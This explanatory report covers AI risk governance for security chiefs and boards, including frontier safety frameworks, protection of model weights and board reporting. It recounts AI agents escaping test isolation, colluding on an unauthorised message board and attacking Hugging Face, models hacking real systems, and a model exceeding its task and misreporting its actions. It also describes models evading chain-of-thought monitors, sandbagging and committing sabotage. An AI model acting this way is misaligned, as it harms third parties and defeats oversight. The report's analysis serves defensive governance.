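Anthropic is the only one of the five to give a named risk officer a share of the final decision. Its Responsible Scaling Officer also handles reports that the company has broken its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Having an officer who also directs research departs from the pattern in the EU's Code of Practice, which keeps the monitoring executive away from research and product development. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which kept the officer but dropped the company's promise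 to pause unilaterally.

Amazon's procedure is the most useful to a security chief, because the chief security officer hears about a dangerous model at the same time as the executive who wants to launch it. OpenAI's framework has a long list of security controls but gives no role to a CISO by title. The company's security chief may well sit on the Safety Advisory Group, but the framework doesn't require it.

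It is hardest to tell who would decide at Google DeepMind. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of its framework, which the company updated in April 2026. A large company may have good reasons to send different cases to different committees, but it is better to settle beforehand who can stop a training run, so that engineers who get an alarming test result on a Friday evening already have that person's name.

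Management makes the decision in all five companies. The reviewers can slow a launch by asking for more evidence, but at OpenAI the chief executive can overrule that request.

### Protecting the weights

The CISO's main task in a safety framework is to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

The research institute RAND published a widely used scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that the company could probably stop:

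| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state hackers on a top-priority operation | A thousand people for years, $1 billion |

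RAND identified 38 kinds of attack, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. Its main recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Cutting the number of engineers who can copy the weights from 300 to 20, as the CISO in the earlier example wanted, would protect them more than most new security products would. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level of security.

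Another defence relies on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in 17 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a megabyte per second, the same theft takes almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit also slows legitimate work, and the CTO's engineers will ask for exceptions.

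OpenAI's standard for High models includes strictly limited access, several approvals for changes to critical systems, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. It cites general security standards such as ISO 27001 and does not use RAND's levels, so an outsider cannot tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. OpenAI added stronger protection and encryption of the weights for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

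### Unreleased models inside the company

An AI developer's staff often use a new model for months before the public does. They may give it access to source code, computing clusters and internal messages, where a mistake could do more damage than in a customer's browser. The CISO therefore has to contain the company's own AI agents as well as guard against outside thieves.

OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. For a model at the High level in hacking, it requires safeguards against misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal use, but it does not define that term. A research team could therefore give a model to 50 engineers with powerful credentials and reasonably claim that the rule did not yet apply.

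OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model, designed to work on its own for long periods, after it misbehaved while staff were using it. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an employee who thought it a good sign that the company would take down a popular system even though this slowed its own progress. Before redeploying the model, OpenAI added a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions.

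After a pause, however, the user decides whether the alarm was false. This is convenient, but the user wants the work finished. Letting the user decide may be acceptable for minor alarms, but when an agent has tried to get past a security limit, someone outside the project should decide.

OpenAI tightened its rules with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it from internal use. A CISO could add a rule that each new model starts with read-only access and a few named users. The model would then get further permissions one at a time, as an employee does, and would not inherit those of the engineer who starts it.

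### How 12 frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation SaferAI assessed what 12 published frameworks commit companies to. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from the approach of Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it ignored, 50% on one it covered moderately well, and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "may consider".

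| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
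| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all its competitors' best commitments would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Governance should also be the easiest to fix, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its auditors without solving any scientific problem. In risk analysis the combined best is only 39%, which suggests nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it well.

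Eight of the companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none committed to a process for finding types of risk not already on its list. It was often unclear who could veto a decision to proceed.

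Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, the company had released a model whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds.

The scores measure documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Detailed promises would earn a company a good score even if it broke them, and careful staff would not make up for a vague framework. xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high.

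SaferAI was not entirely neutral. Three of the researchers helped write the approach that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on the criteria used. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' actions and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for the policy that it replaced in February 2026. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The missing risk officers and auditors are stronger evidence of a real gap, because a company that had them would have little reason to leave them out.

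### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 tested the frameworks. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

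OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a similar account in general terms. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Reducing the safeguards was part of the Preparedness Framework's testing method, which calls for a version of the model that rarely refuses. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means the tests involve the company's least restrained models. The framework had no separate security standard for the tests. It mentioned limits on internet access and monitoring of agents only in an appendix of examples that OpenAI said was not a checklist.

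The isolation controls therefore failed, and a rule that should have backed them up was missing. OpenAI later said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring for customers, but those safeguards don't help in tests that require them to be off.

OpenAI's monitoring was also incomplete. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened. California's suit will test whether OpenAI should have foreseen the intrusion.

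### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in the four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

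In this case, the developer had the right rule, that these tests should run in a simulation, but nobody checked that they did. Danger thresholds would not have helped, because they measure what a model can do and the mistake was in a network setting. An engineer could have found the mistake before the test by trying to reach an ordinary website from inside the environment. It might also have helped to instruct the model to stop and report any sign that the environment was not simulated, because a model told that everything is simulated has reason to dismiss such signs.

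Outside testers need the same rules. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, in which an independent testing company made the configuration mistake and Meta's model hacked a third party. OpenAI has since promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls, but a contract requiring those controls would be stronger.

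### OpenAI's slowdown in August

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Almost four weeks later, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, because waiting would have meant more weeks of work on a dangerous model under weaker controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

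The threshold worked in that it made OpenAI act, but the rule about what to do next was less satisfactory. Taken literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements.

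OpenAI could argue that it no longer needed to halt because it had specified the safeguards by announcing those requirements. But outsiders had no detailed standard to compare them with. Within 25 days the company had written new requirements, tested Astra and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3. The conclusion may be correct, but a standard a company writes under pressure to launch deserves more outside checking than one it wrote two years earlier.

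OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but accepted that the attack had made them more urgent. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

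During the slowdown, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and required monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models used tools. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security limit, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. Because that is expensive, a CISO who wants something similar will need the CTO to fund it as well as agree to it.

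Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month, saying that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company applied its own framework to its own models, so the two decisions cannot show which company was more careful.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

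OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

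Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. That could be an improvement if it puts specialists closer to the models. It could also leave nobody with a view of all the risks together, and the risk categories overlap. For example, a model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to detect every other kind of misuse.

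The Preparedness Framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, but it does not require the company to have a preparedness team or to explain why it reorganises the people who do the tests. A framework could easily fix this by naming the executive responsible for the combined assessment and requiring the company to tell the board before changing that executive's staff or reporting line.

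### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released that month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did is hard to supervise. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

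This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety test stopping a commercial launch. But nobody could have predicted the decision from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it has no pass mark for honesty or for staying within a task. Its thresholds are about what a model can do, though it does treat deception as evidence that safeguards may be inadequate. OpenAI could set a lower bar for its next model without changing the framework.

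Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. Until a government takes them over, a developer can at least publish the tests a model must pass and the scores it needs before the developer knows the model's results.

### New rules since the summer

OpenAI has added several rules outside the Preparedness Framework. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports, sets out how the company will disclose bad behaviour by its models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and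 admits that they are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because a manual stop lets an agent keep working while people decide whether the alarm is real.

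Much of this depends on monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the immediate danger may be small. But a CISO should not let a monitor be the only safeguard between an agent and the internet, and should regularly check how much the monitor misses by running models told to evade it.

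## Reporting AI risk to the board

Boards can overrule management on AI, but directors learn about the company's systems mostly from documents that executives write. A useful report helps them decide, for example, whether to pay for a safeguard, delay a launch or accept a risk. Few directors seem to get such reports. The accounting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of American public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*. Its summary, *Governing what's next* (2026), reports that 82% saw room to improve their board's materials. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that only 18% said the figures they received linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance were good or excellent.

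### What the report should contain

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has also deployed a coding agent, which maintains its software. With invented figures, its quarterly report might contain the following:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Systems in scope and what changed | The bank has 41 uses of AI, six of them high-risk. The coding agent can now change the software that runs customer accounts. The supplier replaced the model behind the refund agent in May. |
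| Largest scenarios | A data leak, a coding agent that damages live systems, and a break-in at the model's supplier |
| Indicators against tolerance | Wrong refunds paid: 14 a month, against a limit of 10. Chance of a loss above $50 million: 2% a year, against a limit of 1%. |
| Incidents and near misses | An employee pasted 300 customer records into a public chatbot. The coding agent tried to delete a live database, and a permission setting stopped it. |
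| Exceptions granted | Two. Under one of them, the fraud team may use an untested model until September 30. The CIO has already renewed it once. |
| What is unknown | Whether the bank could operate for a week without its main supplier, and how much AI staff use on personal phones |
| Decision | Spend $0.5 million a year on a control that halves the supplier risk, rely on the supplier less, or accept the breach of the limit in writing |

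Changes come first in the report because directors can't follow 41 systems. A system that was safe in March may be dangerous in June if somebody has given it new permissions. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), suggests asking management for a map of the AI tools in use, the data each can reach and the rules for governing it. The bank could keep this map in an appendix and put only the changes in the main report. The report should also list the changes planned for the next quarter, since directors want risk reports to look further ahead, according to NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026).

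Directors need to see the size of a risk as well as the strength of the safeguard. After the supplier replaced the model, wrongly approved refunds rose from about 100 a month to 140. The bank's second check still catches 90% of them, so directors who saw only the catch rate would not know about the breach of the limit.

The coding agent's attempt to delete the database caused no losses, so it would not appear in a list of them. But directors should know that only one permission setting protected the database, and that an engineer might change it next month.

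The same part of the report can cover accidents at other companies. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Guy Gecht, board chair of the electronics company Logitech, describes his response to a worldwide outage in 2024 caused by another company's faulty software update. He asked how the companies on whose boards he sits could avoid the same thing, and this led to a review of their crisis plans. A frontier developer's board could have done something similar in September 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its supposedly isolated tests had been connected to the internet. The board could have asked whether anyone had checked the developer's own test environments, and when.

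The report should also show how many times managers have renewed each exception. One exception rarely does much harm, but a company that has granted 30 is in practice following a different policy from the one the board approved.

The list of unknowns is probably the hardest part for an executive to write, because it can look like an admission of incompetence. It becomes easier if each item includes what it would take to find out. The executive could write that the bank would need to switch off the connection to its supplier for a weekend to learn whether it can manage without it, and the directors could then decide whether the answer would justify the disruption.

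A decision put to the board should come with its alternatives, their costs and a recommendation. PwC suggests that the chief AI officer or CIO present together with business leaders, to confirm that technology and business goals match. This makes it harder for either side to blame the other, but it can also hide disagreement. If the chief risk officer wants to suspend a coding agent and the CTO doesn't, the report should give both opinions and say who holds each.

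### A worked example with three scenarios

Sandlin and colleagues recommend assessing AI risks in economic terms, so that a company can compare the controls it might buy. The bank's three scenarios look like this, if each can happen at most once a year:

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 30% | $1.5 million | $0.45 million |
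| Agent damages production systems | 10% | $8 million | $0.80 million |
| Compromised model supplier | 2% | $60 million | $1.20 million |
| Total | | | $2.45 million |

The *expected loss* is the yearly chance of the loss multiplied by its size. It is the average amount the bank would lose per year over a very long time if nothing changed.

The bank can find the chance of at least one event by subtracting the chance of none from 100%. If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the chance of none is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 62%, so the chance of at least one is about 38%. The bank would lose nothing in most years, and it would never lose exactly $2.45 million in a year.

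The board accepts at most a 1% chance a year of losing more than $50 million. A leak and a damaged production system would together cost $9.5 million, so only the supplier event could take losses past that limit. It is the least likely of the three events, but its 2% chance a year is twice what the board allows.

The bank could spend $0.5 million a year to test every update from the supplier in a sealed environment and restrict what the supplier's software can reach. If this cut the chance of the $60 million loss from 2% to 1%, the bank would be back at its limit. Its expected loss would fall by $0.6 million to $1.85 million, so the control would save slightly more than it costs. Spending the same amount to halve the risk of a leak would save only $225,000 a year, and halving the risk from the coding agent would save $400,000.

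The chance of at least one event falls only slightly, from 38.3% to 37.6%. A board that looked only at that figure would think the control had achieved almost nothing.

The 2% is the least reliable number in the calculation. The bank may have records of dozens of past leaks, but it has probably never had a supplier compromised in this way. Suppose its security staff believe the true chance is between 1% and 4%. At 1%, the bank is already within its limit, and the control costs $0.5 million but saves only $0.3 million. At 4%, the control leaves a 2% chance, which still breaks the limit. The report should give the range and explain how it affects the choice. In this case, directors might buy the control and also ask what the bank would need in order to switch suppliers within a day.

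The assumption that the three events are independent is doubtful, because an attacker who controls the supplier's model might use it both to copy customer data and to make the coding agent damage the bank's systems. If the individual chances and losses stay the same, the expected loss is still $2.45 million. But the chance of at least one event in a year could be anywhere from 30%, if the rarer events happened only in years with a leak, to 42%, if no two events ever fell in the same year. The chance of all three in one year is 0.06% if they are independent, but 2% if a compromised supplier always leads to the other two. The total loss in such a year would be $69.5 million. The bank should therefore treat an attack through the supplier as one large scenario and estimate its whole cost.

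### Catastrophic and novel risks

The arithmetic works best for events that happen often enough to count and that the company can survive. It works less well for a frontier developer's worst risks, which are too rare to count and could destroy the company.

A developer's good safety record proves little about its risk of causing a rare disaster. A developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have a 59% chance of getting through five years without one. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1% a year, it would need about 300 years with no disasters and no important changes, but developers release new models every few months.

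Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives a result that depends almost entirely on the guessed probability. Suppose a model could contribute to an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year if the yearly chance is one in a million, and $100 million if it is one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, yet a board might ignore the first result and stop the project over the second.

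Expected losses can also be equal for very different dangers. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people has the same expected toll as a hazard that kills one person every year. The company can study the recurring hazard and fix it after a death or two, but it may get no warning before the larger disaster.

A risk calculation based on the company's own losses also greatly understates the worst outcomes, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a company worth $5 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $5 billion and other people bear the rest.

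A developer can still give its board evidence about these risks. An extract from such a report, again with invented figures, might look like this:

| Evidence | Result this quarter | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The new model is well below the threshold for biological weapons. Testers cannot rule out that it has reached the one for hacking. | Apply the stricter hacking controls until further tests finish on March 3 |
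| Safeguard tests | Outside testers got past the biology safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts, the fastest in nine hours. Last quarter they succeeded once in 40. | Repair the three weaknesses and repeat the tests before release |
| Expert judgement | Five experts separately put the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack using the model at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. | Ask the fifth expert to explain the estimate to the board |

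A board report on whether an AI model has reached a risk threshold has to allow "cannot rule out" as a separate answer from yes and no. OpenAI gave that answer in August 2026, almost four weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. A report that allowed only yes or no would probably have stayed at "no" for those weeks.

Safeguard test results mean little unless directors know how much effort the testers made. Forty failed attempts to bypass a safeguard are strong evidence that it works if a skilled team spent a week on each, but not if each attempt lasted ten minutes. Directors should also avoid reading too much into small changes. A rise from one successful attempt to three could easily be chance, though each success reveals a weakness that somebody can fix.

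The five experts' estimates have a mean of about 1.4% and a median of 0.5%. If the board's limit were 1%, the company would exceed it using the mean but not the median, so whoever chose the method would in effect have made the decision. Directors learn more from the experts' reasons than from either average. The expert who answered 5% may have misunderstood the question, or may know of a line of attack that the other four missed.

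Campos and colleagues still want developers to set a numerical tolerance for such harms. A company can do that and also show a range of estimates, because it needs a limit to see whether its experts disagree about having crossed it. But directors shouldn't mistake a single figure in a report for a measurement.

Deployers also face risks that are too new to estimate from past incidents. The bank's 10% estimate for its coding agent is mostly guesswork during the agent's first months. Until the bank has better evidence, it can report what the agent could damage and how fast staff could repair it. For example, the agent might be able to change 12 systems, and staff might have shown that they can restore nine of them within an hour. The board could then deny the agent access to the other three.

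### How often to report, and what cannot wait

Boards traditionally meet about once a quarter. Sandlin and colleagues think this may be too slow for AI and suggest directors may need information from management monthly or even every two weeks. Deneen DeFiore, the CISO of United Airlines, says in the McKinsey discussion that companies can revisit their principles on AI weekly or daily.

Directors need less information than managers. A reasonable schedule would be one page of indicators each month for the chair of the responsible committee, the full report each quarter, and a yearly review in which the whole board reconsiders its risk tolerances. A small deployer whose only AI is a chatbot could manage with two reports a year. A developer testing a dangerous model might need a weekly call.

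Routine figures can go to the board before it meets. Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI* describes boards that use dashboards for routine reporting and save their meetings for testing management's assumptions.

Some events can't wait for the schedule. A company could write deadlines like these into its policy:

| Event | When to tell the board |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's systems, or someone steals customer data or model weights | The same day, even if it is only a suspicion |
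| A model reaches a danger threshold, or testers cannot rule that out | Before further work on the model |
| The chance of a loss above $50 million exceeds the board's limit | Within two working days |
| An executive overrules the risk officer's or CISO's objection to a launch | Before the launch |
| The law requires the company to notify a regulator of an incident | Before the notice goes out, or at the same time if the deadline is too short |
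| Monitoring of a high-risk system stops for more than 24 hours | The next working day |

The CISO or risk officer should phone the committee chair, who can decide whether to call the other directors. A report about the chief executive should not need their approval.

Waiting for investigators to confirm a theft could delay the call to the chair by weeks, which would defeat its purpose. Some calls will be false alarms, and directors have to accept those without blaming the caller. But a chair who gets three calls a week will stop taking them seriously. The bank's four extra wrong refunds, which cost about $400 a month, can wait for the quarterly report even though they exceed a limit.

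A deadline also can't help if nobody in the company has noticed the incident. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face in July about an attack by OpenAI's own agents, days after it happened. Monitoring failures therefore belong on the list.

### What surveys of boards show

In recent surveys, far more boards discuss AI than have arranged to receive useful information about it. NACD's *Data Pack* (2025) gives answers from 146 people about what their public company boards had done:

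| Activity | Share of boards |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% |
| Adopted a framework for governing AI | 36% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Established metrics for management's reports | 6% |

The last figure represents nine boards. Sandlin and colleagues report 211 respondents for the same survey and slightly different results, such as 21% for the audit, so small differences between the rows mean little. The gap between 62% and 6% is far too large to come from such discrepancies. Without agreed metrics, managers can choose new ones each quarter, and directors can't tell whether anything has improved.

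In a September 2025 survey by Diligent, which sells software to boards, only 22% of public company directors said their board had formal policies on governing or overseeing AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026). Another 60% had discussed the subject or planned to. A global survey by Protiviti found that only 26% of directors discuss AI at every board meeting (*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*).

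Companies have been much quicker to warn investors about AI risk than to report AI expertise on their boards. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (April 2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Disclosed AI expertise among directors rose from 1.5% in 2021 to only 2.7%, compared with 51% for technology expertise in general and 27% for cybersecurity.

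Both trends are imperfect evidence. Lawyers can add a paragraph about AI to an annual report without the company changing how it works, and a company may not list AI as a skill for a director who knows a good deal about it. Still, the contrast suggests that many boards have acknowledged a risk that few of their members have the background to examine.

Smaller companies disclose less. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) examined 3,048 American companies and found that 245 (8%) disclosed that their board oversaw AI. Some of the other companies' boards probably oversee AI too, without the company disclosing it.

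In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI, while 25% thought it had little or no fluency. Morrison (2026) reports in *AI Governance* that 67% of boards build their knowledge through discussions in regular meetings, 49% through briefings by management or experts, and 42% through outside advisers. Many directors are therefore learning about AI partly from the managers whose AI projects they have to judge.

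Surveys from later in 2026 show little sign that boards have caught up. The *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) found that the most significant challenge boards expected was keeping pace with AI and other new technology. In PwC's survey, 71% of directors named AI as a skill their board needed to strengthen, more than twice as many as named any other skill.

The newest figures come from NACD's outlook for 2027, published on December 9. EconoTimes' *Directors Make AI Oversight a 2027 Priority as Just 28% Feel Prepared* (2026) reports that 28% of directors felt very or fully prepared to oversee AI, and 19% were very or extremely confident in their board's AI oversight processes. 24% of boards received reports on the financial effects of their AI investments. That figure isn't comparable with the 6% from 2025, because a board can receive financial reports without setting any metrics itself.

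These surveys all record opinions or disclosures, so they can't show whether companies have fewer accidents when their boards get better reports. Directors who feel unprepared may also understand the problem better than those who feel prepared.

Some directors now use AI to read their board papers. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* covers a survey of 104 directors, carried out with Diligent's research institute. In the previous six months, 82% had used generative AI in their board work, and about 30% had used it to summarise board materials. Only 6% reported a formal policy written for the board. Two of the survey's results are hard to reconcile, because almost half of the directors had heard of directors using public AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case in which board materials had gone into an unapproved tool.

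A report on AI risk lists the company's weaknesses, so it would be useful to an attacker. Before sending it to directors, the CISO should give them an approved AI tool for summarising it. Keeping the report to two pages also gives directors less reason to summarise it, and makes it less likely that a chatbot will leave out the part about what is unknown.

### Heat maps, good news and jargon

Many risk reports rely on a *heat map*, a grid that plots each risk by likelihood and impact, with the worst corner in red. Manjula Talreja, who sits on several technology companies' boards, says in the McKinsey discussion that a CISO used to present one to her audit committee, but that with AI "those days are gone".

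The bank's three scenarios show what goes wrong. Suppose the bank scores likelihood and impact from one to three and multiplies them:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 3 | 1 | 3 | $0.45 million |
| Agent damages production systems | 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.80 million |
| Compromised model supplier | 1 | 3 | 3 | $1.20 million |

The coding agent ranks highest on the map. The supplier ties with the data leak, although its expected loss is almost three times as large and it alone exceeds the board's limit. If the bank buys the $0.5 million control, the supplier stays in the same square because its likelihood already had the lowest score. Directors using the map would therefore see no reason to buy the control and couldn't tell whether it had worked.

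A heat map can still help managers sort a long list of risks quickly, but the board report should replace each risk's colour with a range of probabilities, a range of losses and the limit.

Isenberg, the McKinsey partner who moderated the discussion, said that fewer than 25% of boards look at cybersecurity metrics that relate to business impact. Many other metrics count activity, such as employees trained or attacks blocked, and these counts nearly always look good. PwC warns that counts of users or sessions may reflect experimentation, or even misuse, rather than value.

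PwC's own suggested risk measures are better, but a manager could still improve most of them without making the company safer. They include the share of AI uses the company has sorted by risk, the share of high-risk systems that pass testing, the number of significant incidents reported to senior leaders, and the share of problems fixed on time. Staff can lower the incident count by reporting fewer incidents, and managers can raise the share of problems fixed on time by setting later deadlines. None of the four gives the size of a possible loss or compares it with a limit.

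Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people being supervised set the terms of their own supervision. To avoid this, the board should choose the main indicators and keep their definitions fixed for at least a year. If management wants to change an indicator, the report should show the old and new versions side by side for a few quarters. If an indicator disappears just as it starts to look bad, the board should ask why.

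Directors can also make bad news a normal part of every meeting. PwC suggests asking management about the most significant issue since the last meeting and how it was resolved. An executive who reports no issues for a whole year probably hasn't been looking for them.

Jargon can hide bad news even when nobody intends it to. Suppose the CISO writes that "recall on the prompt-injection classifier declined from 0.98 to 0.94". Most directors would see a small drop in a high score. In plain words, a filter that used to miss two in every 100 attempts to trick the bank's AI agents now misses six, three times as many.

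### OpenAI's board in 2023

The best-known dispute about what an AI company told its board took place at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and OpenAI agreed within five days to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

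Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes were working.

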